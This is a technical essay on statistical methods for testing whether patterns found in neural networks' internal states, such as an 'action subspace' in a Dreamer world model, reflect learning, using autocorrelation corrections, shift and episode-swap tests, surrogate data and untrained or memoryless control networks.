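$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett.

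Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.95 in the cart recording. Then $ab$ is 0.9025, and 1,000 time steps are equivalent to 1,000 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 51 independent observations. The 5% threshold rises from 0.062 to about 0.28, so the observed correlation of 0.25 is no longer significant (its p-value is about 0.08).

| Correlation between neighbouring steps, both series | Effective observations in 1,000 steps | 5% threshold for a correlation |
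|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 105 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.63 |

The correction is large only when both series change slowly. If the latent activity has $a$ = 0.95 but the pushes change erratically, with $b$ = 0.3, there are still about 556 effective observations.

For brain scans, Afyouni and colleagues needed a more general version of the correction. They correlated activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. A test at the 5% level should give about six false positives, but the uncorrected test gave 40 and the corrected test gave three.

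A p-value just above the cutoff, like the researcher's 0.08, depends heavily on the estimates of $a$ and $b$. If both were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the result would be borderline. Real latent activity may also have slow trends that a first-order model doesn't capture. Harris fitted such a model to each simulated series and tested the residuals, but still found too many false positives. The effective sample size is best used as a quick check on whether a result deserves a more careful test. It also helps in deciding how much more data to collect. With both autocorrelations at 0.95, 10,000 steps would be equivalent to about 512 observations and the threshold would be 0.09, so a correlation that stayed at 0.25 would be well above it.

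### Searching many directions

The threshold of 0.28 applies to one direction chosen in advance. With 51 effective observations, the strongest of 20 unrelated directions will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with the pushes. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 20 directions, this raises the threshold to about 0.41. The researcher with the notebook had four stable directions and reported the one that tracked the action, so the relevant threshold is about 0.35. This assumes that the researcher chose the four without looking at the actions and tried nothing else.

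A probe that combines directions has even more freedom. If $p$ unrelated directions predict the push in a linear regression on $n$ independent observations, the expected $R^2$ is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

For 20 directions, this is 0.02 with 1,000 observations and 0.4 with 51. So with 51 observations, a probe on 20 useless directions could appear to explain 40% of the variation in the agent's pushes, far more than the 6% that the researcher's single direction explains.

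The usual protection is to fit the probe on some data and score it on the rest, but this works only if the two parts are independent. Harris tested several ways of dividing a single recording, again with unrelated series. When randomly chosen time points were held out, the neurons appeared to predict the behaviour in every simulation, because each held-out point had near-identical neighbours in the training data. Holding out continuous blocks still gave false positives in 92% of simulations of a drifting behavioural variable, and training only on the past to predict the future gave them in 61%. These rates stay high because a trend that spans the recording is present in both parts, wherever the recording is divided.

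The researcher should therefore hold out whole episodes that start from fresh random conditions. For example, they could choose the direction using 50 episodes, fix its weights, and calculate its correlation with the pushes separately in each of 50 new episodes. An ordinary test of whether the 50 correlations average zero is then reasonable, since each episode contributes one number, however slowly the signals change within it.

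Every choice that affects the result has to come from the first 50 episodes, including the number of directions, the type of probe and the time lag between activity and push. Neuroskeptic (2009), in *More Brain Voodoo, and This Time, It's Not Just fMRI*, describes a dispute in brain imaging over what Ed Vul and colleagues called the "non-independence error". Researchers picked out the parts of the brain that correlated best with a measure of personality or emotion, then reported the strength of the correlation from the same data. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, avoided a similar error when they tested whether changes in the Earth's orbit were related to the ends of ice ages. They did not use earlier estimates of the delay between orbit and climate, because those estimates also came from the Earth's history.

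### Shifting one series in time

Another approach is to build a null distribution, the range of correlations that would arise if states and actions were unrelated. The researcher creates many artificial recordings that break any link between the two, calculates the correlation in each, and counts how many are at least as strong as the real one. If $k$ out of $N$ are, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. The artificial recordings have to vary as slowly as the real one. Shuffling the time steps fails because it removes the autocorrelation, which makes the null correlations much too weak.

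A circular shift keeps most of the autocorrelation. The researcher moves the action record later by, say, 300 steps, places the 300 pushes that run off the end at the beginning, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this for many shifts gives the null distribution. However, the shifted record has a join where the end of the original meets its start. If the cart starts at rest and finishes in a violent swing, the record jumps from one to the other in a single step, which never happens in a real episode. These jumps weaken the null correlations, and Harris found many more false positives than with a shift that has no join.

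That safer version discards data instead of wrapping it round. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, gives the procedure and a proof, and Yuan and Shou later arrived at the same test independently. For the cart it would go as follows:

1. Remove the first 19 and last 19 pushes, leaving the central 962.
2. Correlate these with the latent activity from the same 962 steps.
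3. Slide the window of latent activity one step at a time, up to 19 steps earlier and 19 steps later, and recalculate the correlation each time.
4. Report a correlation at the 5% level only if the unshifted value is the strongest of the 39.

If the series are unrelated and the latent activity is stationary, the unshifted correlation will be stronger than those of the 19 shifts on either side at most one time in 20. A limit of one in 39 isn't guaranteed, because neighbouring shifts give similar values. A shift is a peak if its correlation is stronger than those of the 19 shifts on either side. Two peaks cannot be within 19 steps of each other, because each would have to be stronger than the other, so any 20 consecutive shifts contain at most one. Since every shift is equally likely to be a peak, the probability that the unshifted one is a peak is at most 1/20.

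The shift test works with any measure of association, including measures for agents that can only push left or right. Harris simulated pairs of two-valued series that kept the same value for many steps at a time. The test gave 10 false positives in 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

A process is stationary if its probabilities are the same at every time step, across all the episodes that could have occurred. Cart episodes are usually not stationary at the start, when the agent is still correcting the initial tilt. The researcher can drop the opening steps, much as Yuan and Shou let two of their simulated systems settle before recording data. If the average activity follows a fixed trend over the episode, the researcher can subtract the trend, shift the remainder and add the trend back.

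The test can also miss real correlations. If the cart swings with a regular period of 15 steps, a shift of 15 lines the series up again and the unshifted correlation no longer stands out. The same happens if activity follows the push after a delay, because the strongest correlation is then at some other shift. Dreamer has two natural delays to test, one for the previous push and one for the next. Under Yuan and Shou's rule, testing two delays requires a 2.5% threshold for each and shifts extended to 39 steps each way.

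### Swapping records between episodes

With several episodes, the researcher can swap whole action records between episodes instead of shifting them in time. For example, the latent activity from episode 1 might be paired with the pushes from episode 4, and the activity from episode 2 with the pushes from episode 1. The researcher doesn't need to run the network again, because only the pairing in the analysis changes. If activity and pushes are related, the true pairing should give a stronger total correlation than nearly all the false ones. Harris recommends at least five episodes, which can be paired in 120 ways. The researcher's 1,000 steps would be too few if episodes last 500 steps, because two episodes allow only one false pairing.

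Swapping episodes doesn't require stationarity. It always pairs step 10 of one episode with step 10 of another, so a pattern that all episodes share, such as strong pushes at the start, also appears in the false pairings and cannot produce a false positive.

The test requires the episodes to be interchangeable. Harris gives the example of an animal recorded over several days while both the recording quality and the animal's performance decline. Recorded neural activity and behaviour then both vary with the day, so the true pairing shows a stronger correlation than mismatched pairings even if the two have no closer connection. The equivalent mistake with a world model would be to pool episodes with long and short poles, or from early and late in training. Episodes must also be cut to the same length, which may remove the part where the pole falls.

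Harris found that the most reliable method requires the experimenter to randomise one of the variables. This is easy in a simulator. The researcher can use a known rule to add a small random push to each of the agent's own pushes, then correlate the latent activity with the added pushes alone. The researcher then uses the same rule to generate thousands of other random sequences that the network never received. If the activity predicts the sequence that was actually added better than it predicts nearly all of these, the added pushes affected the latent state.

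This is the only test here that establishes a direction of cause, from push to state, but the result is less informative for a world model than for a mouse. Dreamer's architecture already feeds the push into the recurrent state, so some effect is almost certain. Large random pushes would also take the cart into situations the trained agent never encounters.

### Surrogate data that keep simpler features

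A researcher may want to explain a whole pattern, such as four stable directions that together track the action, rather than a single correlation. The null recordings must then preserve any ordinary features that might produce the pattern by themselves. Such artificial recordings are called surrogate data.

One common method splits a series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them together again, which preserves the average strength of slow and fast changes. According to Yuan and Shou, it is valid if the series is stationary and Gaussian, meaning that its values jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. The actions of an agent that switches between full left and full right are not Gaussian. In Harris's simulations with slowly drifting signals, the method gave many more false positives than the shift test without a join. Each artificial series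 ends close to where it began, which a drifting signal rarely does, and this mismatch weakens the null correlations.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, extended the idea to many neurons. They asked whether the elaborate patterns neuroscientists had reported in the joint activity of large groups of neurons were an expected by-product of three simpler facts: activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar experimental conditions produce similar activity. They generated surrogate data with the same averages and the same covariances across times, neurons and conditions as the real data, but otherwise as random as possible. They ran the original analysis on the real and the surrogate data.

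One of their cases was the motor cortex of reaching monkeys, where earlier research had found that the activity of the whole population followed a simple dynamical rule. The rule fitted the real recordings better than it fitted surrogates that preserved all three features, so those features alone did not explain the fit.

For the cart, the conditions could be different starting tilts of the pole. The researcher would record all 256 units over time for each tilt, generate surrogates with matching averages and covariances, and repeat the entire search on each surrogate, including the selection of the four directions. If the surrogates often contain four equally stable directions with a correlation of 0.25, smoothness and correlated units are enough to explain the finding. Recording the strongest correlation from each surrogate also corrects for the number of directions searched, and it is less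 strict than a Bonferroni correction when the directions overlap.

A comparison with surrogates can rule out a feature as the explanation for a correlation only if the surrogates preserve that feature. For example, many recurrent units have bounded activity that is often near its upper or lower limit. Surrogates matched on averages and covariances may lack this feature, so the real network could differ from them for a reason unrelated to actions. A researcher who thinks of such a feature can build a stricter surrogate that preserves it, but no surrogate preserves every uninteresting feature.

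### Time, position and reward

The cart's position can be a confounder, a variable that affects two quantities and so makes them correlate. Suppose the agent tends to push right when the cart is left of centre, and activity along the direction also rises as the cart moves left. Activity and pushes will then be correlated in every new episode, even though the activity may have little to do with actions. The correlation can pass the shift test and the swap test, because both activity and pushes depend on the cart's positions in that episode.

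If the effects are linear, the partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for the confounder. With $x$ for activity, $y$ for the push and $z$ for position (counted as distance to the left), it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If activity and push each have a correlation of 0.5 with position, then position alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between them, which equals the correlation the researcher found. The partial correlation is therefore zero. If each had a correlation of 0.3 with position instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.18.

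The researcher can avoid assuming linear effects by comparing only moments when the cart is in nearly the same place. To do this, they divide the track into short sections, calculate the correlation between activity and push within each one, and average the results. Shorter sections remove more of the confounding but contain fewer moments to compare.

Time in the episode is easier to control for. The agent may push hard at first and gently later, while a unit's activity rises slowly from the first step to the last. With 100 episodes, the researcher can take step 41 from each and correlate activity with push across the 100 pairs. This holds time exactly constant. The pairs are also independent, because each comes from a different episode, so the ordinary threshold of about 0.2 for 100 observations applies. Repeating the calculation at other steps shows whether the relationship lasts through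 the episode, though neighbouring steps will give similar answers and don't count as separate confirmations.

Position varies within an episode, so a test that accounts for it must also deal with autocorrelation. Harris warns that this is much harder than testing a simple correlation, and that swapping action records alone is no longer valid, because the pushes from episode 4 do not match the positions in episode 1. He proposes an approximate test that compares episodes in pairs. For episodes 1 and 4, the researcher removes from the activity in episode 1 whatever a linear function of the positions in either episode can predict. The remaining activity should correlate better with the pushes from episode 1 than with those from episode 4. Averaging the difference between these correlations over all the other episodes gives a score for episode 1, and a standard test shows whether the episodes'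 scores average more than zero. The test assumes that position has a linear effect on activity and that the scores are spread roughly symmetrically.

Controlling for reward requires more caution. In the cart task, every step with the pole upright earns the same reward, so reward cannot explain a correlation during those steps. In a task with varying rewards, a rewarding situation might change both the latent state and the agent's behaviour, so it would make sense to compare moments with equal reward. But if the push affects the reward, this comparison can create a correlation. Suppose a task gives a high reward only when the push matches the cart's direction of travel. Among high-reward moments, the two always match, even if they are unrelated overall, so any latent activity that tracks the direction of travel will also seem to track the push. The researcher should hold constant only variables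 that could have influenced both the activity and the push, which requires some knowledge of how the task works.

### What a valid correlation establishes

Suppose the researcher fixes the direction in advance, runs 100 new episodes, and still finds a correlation of 0.25 after accounting for time and position. Activity and push are then associated in episodes of this kind. Yuan and Shou cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are dependent, either one affects the other, perhaps indirectly, or something else affects both. In Dreamer, pushes affect the state, the state affects later pushes, and the cart's movement, of which position is only one aspect, affects both.

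The timing of the correlation doesn't distinguish between these routes. Because the agent often repeats its last push, activity that merely records the previous push will also predict the next one. The correlation would be just as strong if the policy and the predictor gave the direction a weight of zero.

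## Control networks: untrained, memoryless and fed the wrong actions

Dreamer feeds each push into the recurrent state and computes the next push from that state, so a world model's latent state would correlate somewhat with the agent's actions even if the network had learned nothing. To find out how much of the 0.25 these two connections produce by themselves, the researcher can repeat the whole analysis on control networks, each of which lacks one possible source of the pattern.

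### Correlations that the architecture builds in

A single unit with random weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that at each step it keeps 90% of its previous value, then adds a fixed multiple of the last push and some other inputs $u_t$ that have nothing to do with the push:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + w\,a_{t-1} + u_t$$

Suppose also that the pushes and the other inputs are independent from step to step, and that the other inputs have twice the variance of $w\,a_{t-1}$. The correlation between the unit and the last push is then

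$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.9^2}{1+2}} \approx 0.25$$

This matches the correlation in the notebook, even though the unit has learned nothing. Smoother pushes would strengthen the correlation, because the older pushes still present in the unit would resemble the latest one. If neighbouring pushes had a correlation of 0.95, as in the earlier calculations for the cart, the unit's correlation would be about 0.78.

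The connection from the state to the next push has a similar effect. If the policy were a weighted sum of the units, activity along the direction defined by its weights would equal the next push, even with random weights. Dreamer's policy is more complicated and also uses the stochastic state, so the correlation between activity and the next push will be weaker, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

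An experiment in *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) shows how much a direct input can affect a probe's results. A recurrent network with 192 units learned to predict a signal with four channels, one of which changed whenever the system acted. The system acted in bursts, and Ye tested whether a probe could tell from the network's state that a burst had ended within the last 50 steps. The probe detected only 12.3% of these moments, even though training had pushed the network to represent them. When Ye added a running average of the size of recent actions as an input, detection rose to 56.5%. Ye describes this as a step towards explicit self-representation. A simpler explanation is that the probe recovered information that Ye had supplied, since the running average shrinks by only 5% per step once the actions stop and still has about 8% of its value after 50 steps.

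The same problem affects rollouts, because the model receives an action before predicting each new state. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover the action from the change between consecutive latent states. They compared real changes, which the encoder computed from actual observations, with changes that the model predicted. On a cube-moving task, they added a training term that made actions easier to recover from predicted changes. The probe's squared error fell from 0.37 to 0.11 on predicted changes but only to 0.34 on real ones, also from 0.37, and the planning success rate rose from 74% to 78%. When they applied the term to real changes instead, the error on those fell to 0.16 and the success rate rose to 84%. Probes trained on predicted changes could also fail on real ones. A researcher who finds an action subspace in rollouts should therefore check that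 the same probe works on states computed from real observations.

### What each control removes

If a control lacks several possible sources of the pattern, the researcher cannot tell which one mattered. An untrained memoryless network, for example, lacks both learning and memory. It is better to remove one source at a time:

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps | What a surviving pattern means |
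|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless model, trained without recurrence | everything from earlier steps | training and the present input | the pattern does not require memory |
| Trained network with its state reset at every step | memory, but only during the analysis | weights from training with memory | the present input is enough to produce the pattern in this network |
| Untrained recurrent network | everything that training adds | the architecture and an echo of recent inputs | the architecture and the data are enough |
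| Network trained on shuffled sequences | the order of events in training | every image and every push | the network did not have to learn how the cart moves |
| Network with matched noise in place of actions | the connection from the state to the next push | the average, spread and smoothness of the pushes | it does not matter that the agent chose the pushes |

The researcher has to decide what the memoryless model receives as its present input. If the input includes the previous push, a probe will recover that push from almost any version of the model, trained or not. The researcher can instead train two memoryless models, one on the image and the previous push and one on the image alone. A pattern that appears only in the model given the push comes from that direct input.

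Resetting the trained network's state is quicker because it requires no new training. A pattern that survives the reset doesn't need memory. But a pattern may disappear only because the reset disrupted the network, since a blank state in the middle of an episode is unlike anything in its training.

The researcher can train a control network on episodes whose steps have been shuffled, keeping each image with its push, and then analyse the network on ordinary episodes. This network cannot have learned how the cart moves, though its state will still contain some information about recent inputs. Shuffling also makes the training data change more abruptly from step to step than it would in a real episode. Swapping whole action records between training episodes avoids this, because the images and the pushes both stay smooth and lose only their relationship to each other.

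A pattern that survives without recurrence may still have a function. The right push depends partly on the pole's angle, which a single image shows, so a direction that carries the angle to the policy would be useful with or without memory. But the memoryless model cannot use that direction for anything that depends on memory. If the direction stores recent pushes, or combines them into an estimate of speed, the pattern should weaken or disappear when the recurrence is removed.

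A pattern in an untrained network may acquire a function later, because training can adjust other weights to use it. Finding the pattern there therefore shows only that its existence is not evidence of learning.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

The dead salmon that Bennett and colleagues scanned in 2009 was a control of this kind, since a dead fish produces scanner data but has no thoughts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its literature review includes many examples. In one, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, found apparently interpretable ones in transformers with random weights.

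Besides finding weak correlations in a random version of BERT, the researchers trained a simple probe on each layer's activity, averaged over the words of each sentence. The probe predicted the film reviews' verdicts with some success on held-out sentences. This can work because a random network still turns different words into different numbers. The average therefore depends on which words the sentence contains, and the probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review.

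Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot show whether a successful probe depends on anything the network learned. The revised version of the paper therefore describes a test that compares the trained network with random ones. For the cart, it would go as follows:

1. Measure the strength of the pattern in the trained network, for example the correlation between its best direction and the pushes.
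2. Make $B$ copies of the network with new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on every copy, including the search for directions, and count the number $k$ in which the pattern is at least as strong.
4. Calculate the p-value in the same way as for artificial recordings, which gives $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

With $B$ random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(B+1)$, even if none of them matches the trained one. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them. With 100, the minimum is 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using only a few limits how strong the evidence can be.

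The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the random networks, though the later layers trended upward. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.

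The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. The researchers randomised the model's processing layers but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone had an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the random baseline's standard deviation. The trained layers had therefore added some geographical structure, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

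A pattern may be real even if it is no stronger in the trained network than in the random ones. Words themselves carry information about parts of speech, and random layers preserve it, so a probe can recover it from both trained and random networks. The comparison measures how much training adds, and the researcher should report that difference alongside the p-value.

Randomising every weight is only one of the null models (versions of the system that lack the supposed mechanism) that the paper proposes. Each of the others would answer a different question about the cart:

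- Randomising one block of weights shows where the pattern comes from. If it survives when only the recurrent weights are random, the trained encoder and the direct inputs may be enough to produce it.
- Rotating the latent state at random turns each unit into a mixture of all the units. This tests a claim about a particular unit, such as "unit 17 carries the push". It is no use against a claim about linear decodability, because a linear probe can undo the rotation.
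- Partly trained versions show when the pattern arose. If the four stable directions in the notebook already looked the same before the first training step, their stability has nothing to do with learning.
- Shuffling the labels, in this case the pushes, shows how well the probe can do when there is nothing to find. The shuffling has to preserve the smoothness of the pushes, for the reasons given in the discussion of autocorrelation.

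The paper also mentions permuted inputs and controls that preserve the task. Most of these checks take little compute. None requires retraining the original network, and several need only one extra pass of the data through it.

### Echoes in an untrained recurrent network

BERT has no recurrent state, so tests on its random versions underestimate what a random network with memory can do. A closer comparison for the cart is a neuroscience study, *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which trained recurrent networks on a task designed for mice. An odour signals that a drop of liquid will arrive between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, but on 10% of trials the drop never comes. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that the trial has no reward. An ideal observer would track the probability of being in each possible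 stage of the trial (25 in the simulation), a set of probabilities called a belief.

The networks were trained only to predict future reward, yet a linear readout recovered the beliefs from the activity of 50 units with an average $R^2$ of 0.67 across 12 networks. Before training, the same readout had an $R^2$ of 0.41. In an easier version of the task, where the reward always came, the figures were 0.61 after training and 0.38 before. The untrained networks therefore reached about three fifths of the trained $R^2$, so comparing the trained networks with zero would overstate how much of the result came from learning.

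The untrained networks succeed because their activity retains traces of recent inputs. An odour sets off activity that changes from step to step as it passes through the random connections, so the pattern at any moment depends on how long ago the odour came. With enough units, a trained readout can combine these patterns into almost any function of recent inputs. Engineers deliberately use this effect in echo state networks, which leave the recurrent weights random and train only the readout.

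The strength of the echo depends on how the random weights are set. Hennig and colleagues varied the scale of the initial recurrent weights and found that, over a range of scales, untrained networks with a trained readout predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained networks. At other scales the echoes can fade almost at once, so a trained network would easily outperform its control even if it had learned little. The fairest control uses the same initial scale as the trained network, and a few larger scales are worth trying too.

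One measure did separate trained from untrained networks reliably. Hennig and colleagues counted how many steps the activity took to return to its resting state after an odour and after a reward. Activity that represents a belief should take longer to settle after an odour, because the reward may come as late as 14 steps afterwards, whereas a new trial can begin about 10 steps after a reward. They found this longer memory for odours in every trained network but not in the untrained ones, and the difference held across networks of different sizes. The untrained networks also had memory, but its duration was not adapted to the task.

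The researcher could run a similar test on the cart by adding one extra push and measuring how long activity along the direction takes to return to normal. If the direction helps to predict the cart's movement, the change in activity should last about as long as the push remains useful for that prediction. In a random network, the initial weights would determine how long the change lasts.

### Matching size and performance

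A control should have as many units as the network it is compared with, because a larger state gives a probe more features to use. Hennig and colleagues found that readouts from untrained networks improved as the number of units grew. Comparing a trained network of 256 units with an untrained one of 50 would therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

Deleting a network's recurrent weights to make it memoryless also reduces its capacity to learn, even though the number of units stays the same. In a simple recurrent layer with 256 units, 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights connect the previous state to the present one. The researcher can replace them with an ordinary layer of 65,536 weights that processes only the present input, so that both networks have the same number of units and weights.

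Performance is harder to match. If the memoryless model can't detect how fast the pole is falling, its agent will probably drop the pole more often, so the two agents' episodes will differ. A direction might then track the pushes in only one network because one agent mostly makes small corrections while the other moves erratically. Giving both networks the same recorded images and pushes removes this difference from the analysis, but not from their training.

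The researcher could also supply the speeds of the cart and pole as inputs. A memoryless model then has everything it needs to balance the pole, and the two agents can reach similar returns. If the direction still appears only in the recurrent network, better performance no longer explains the difference. Alternatively, the researcher could compare the memoryless model with an earlier version of the recurrent network that had the same prediction error.

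Hennig and colleagues also found that networks can perform equally well with different representations. Trained networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, but readouts recovered much less of the beliefs from them than from larger networks. The task therefore didn't require the full set of beliefs, even though the larger networks represented it well.

### Patterns that survive without recurrence

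Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus that seem specialised for navigation. Place cells are active when an animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for units like these in networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. These networks process each image separately, have no memory and never learn to navigate.

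The researchers placed a simulated agent in a virtual room at 289 positions, with 24 views from each, and passed the images through the networks. Linear readouts recovered the agent's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall, even at positions not used to fit them. Many units met the standard criteria for place, head-direction and border cells. Readouts from untrained networks also did far better than chance. Nearby positions give similar views, so activity in almost any network that processes the images will vary smoothly with position.

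Luo, Mok and Love then excluded the units with the strongest spatial responses and retrained the readouts. This had little effect, and excluding the same number of randomly chosen units gave similar results. Information about location was therefore spread widely across the network. But they excluded the units only from the readouts and did not ablate them while the network ran, so the experiment shows that decoding did not require these units but does not test whether the network used them.

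Their results do not cover grid cells, which they did not test. These spatial cells are active at regularly spaced points across a room. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* cites several studies in which recurrent networks developed grid-like activity after being trained to track their position by adding up their own movements. That task requires memory, so a single image could not replace the recurrence.

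A second example comes from latent reasoning models, language models that do part of their reasoning in internal states instead of words. One such model, Coconut, feeds its latest internal state back in as the next input for several steps before it writes an answer. Earlier researchers studied these states, called latent thoughts, in a task that requires finding a path through a network of linked concepts. The thoughts seemed to contain several possible paths at first and later mainly those that led to the target. This looked like breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores all the options at one distance before going further.

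Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control with the same format and sequence of lessons as Coconut, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the fed-back states. The control showed the same search-like pattern. They also trained a version of Coconut that kept the recurrence but often mixed in lessons from other stages, and its pattern was reversed. The pattern therefore depended on the order of the lessons and did not require the recurrence.

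They also tested whether the models needed their latent thoughts by removing those thoughts and measuring accuracy. CODI, another latent reasoning model, learned by imitating written reasoning.

| Model | Path-finding | Path-finding, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed lessons | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
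| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut and the control had similar accuracy on the path-finding task, so differences in performance don't complicate the comparison. Removing Coconut's thoughts made almost no difference on this task, even though the search-like pattern had appeared there. In arithmetic, the thoughts clearly mattered for Coconut and CODI. But researchers had cited the fact that thoughts could be decoded into intermediate results as evidence of a "scratchpad", and this pattern again appeared without recurrence. The control's thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did.

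The arithmetic results also show why removing a mechanism from a trained network differs from training without it. Coconut's accuracy fell to 7.7% without its thoughts, but the control, which was trained without the recurrence, reached 26.4%. Coconut's accuracy therefore probably fell partly because it had learned to rely on the thoughts, rather than only because the task requires them. The control still has memory, since it can look back at the earlier text like any transformer. Aswal and colleagues removed only the feedback of internal states.

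### How a variable enters the state

Control networks show what is possible without a given source of information. They don't show which source the original network uses when several are available. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied this in small simulated environments, where the experimenter knew all the variables that a world model ought to represent. A variable can enter the latent state by four routes:

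- Single frames: every observation shows the variable, as with an object's colour.
- Recurrence: the variable appears once and the network has to remember it, as with an instruction shown only at the start.
- Filtering: no single observation shows the variable, but a series of them does, as with friction.
- Supervision: training requires the network to predict the variable, or something that depends on it, such as a reward.

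When four variables were visible in every frame, a model that learned only to reconstruct its observations represented all four, and training it to predict reward added nothing. When a cue appeared early in the episode and then vanished, the recurrent state retained it regardless of the training objective, but less well over longer delays. This retention is another built-in effect that someone could mistake for purposeful memory.

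Vakalis isolated filtering by using a fixed property of the environment that no single frame revealed, but that the model could infer from the whole series of observations and actions. When Vakalis hid the actions or replaced them with those from another episode, the probe did no better than it would have with no information. This is good evidence that the model had used the correct actions to infer the property.

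To test the effect of supervision, Vakalis used images with a prominent distraction that took up much of the latent state. Training the model to predict one to four independent combinations of the relevant variables added the same number of directions to the state. When Vakalis shuffled the targets in the two-variable version, the probe's $R^2$ for the variables fell to −0.04. The distraction was still decodable, with an $R^2$ of 0.40, so the shuffling had not simply broken the network.

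Echoes and direct inputs can make many things decodable without learning, but a trained network doesn't necessarily retain everything available in its inputs. In one environment, a simple calculation on successive observations recovered a variable with an $R^2$ of 0.81, but probes found no sign of it anywhere in the trained state. Tracking it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis trained the same kind of model to predict the variable directly, the $R^2$ from the state rose to 0.78.

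Vakalis then made the same variable available by two routes, single frames and the response to known actions over time. Either route was sufficient when the other was absent during training. Vakalis estimated how much the model needed each route by calculating how much the training loss would rise without it. Before training, Vakalis predicted that the model would use the route whose removal would raise the loss more, and chose two settings that differed in which route that was.

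The prediction failed, because the model used the single frames in both settings and in every training run. It did so even in the setting where losing the temporal route would have been more harmful. When Vakalis removed the frame route during training in that setting, a probe recovered the variable through the temporal route with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The model could therefore use the temporal route, but didn't when the frames were available. The experiment doesn't explain why the model used the frames instead. Near the point where the temporal route first became detectable, training runs with identical settings gave different outcomes.

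This limits what a memoryless model can show about the cart. If a direction appears in both the memoryless and the recurrent network, it doesn't require memory. The recurrent network might still produce it from memory, just as Vakalis's model could obtain the variable in two ways. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to remove one source of information at a time from the recurrent network.

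Vakalis did this by freezing the trained model and replacing one stream of information with the corresponding stream from another episode. A route counted as the carrier only if the result passed several checks:

- replacing that route's information made the probe's accuracy fall;
- replacing the other route's information did not;
- replacing both left the probe with no information;
- a placebo replacement, which should not matter, had no effect;
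- the probe worked on a model known to use the route in question.

Vakalis also checked that the replacements stayed within the range of ordinary inputs, and treated a failed check as a measurement failure rather than as evidence for either route.

The researcher could use the same method to find out how the last push reaches the "action subspace". The network receives the push directly, but it could also compute the push from how the cart moved between two images. The researcher would keep the images from one episode and supply the pushes from another. If activity in the subspace follows the substituted pushes, the direct input carries the information. If it still matches the pushes that moved the cart, the network is computing them from the motion.

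A probe may also miss a weak route. In a recurrent model trained on recorded sequences, probing the temporal route gave an $R^2$ of about −0.03, no better than guessing, but the route still slightly improved the model's predictions. Vakalis therefore treats a failed probe as a limit on what that probe can detect and does not conclude that the information is absent.

### Replacing the actions with matched noise

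Supplying the pushes from another episode tests the connection from the action to the state, while matched noise tests the connection from the state to the next action. In another of Ye's experiments, the system's action was a weighted sum of its internal state and altered one channel of the signal. The control replaced the action with random noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. Ye then disconnected the actions for 2,000 steps. The network that had generated its own actions recovered to 74.8% of its normal prediction accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the control. Ye interprets this as evidence that the network had implicitly learned to distinguish the changes it caused from those it did not.

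The comparison controls for the obvious statistical features of the actions, such as smoothness, which can arise simply because the policy reads a slowly changing state. But the recurrent weights were random and fixed throughout this test, and only the prediction layer was trained. The difference between the two networks is therefore not evidence that training built a structure in the recurrent state. The figures also come from a single seed.

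The noise was also harder to predict than the real actions. The network computed each action from its own state, so the prediction layer could learn to predict the action's effect from that state. It could not predict the noise this way, because the noise contained fresh randomness at every step. The network with real actions might therefore have recovered better because its actions had been more predictable, not because it had caused them.

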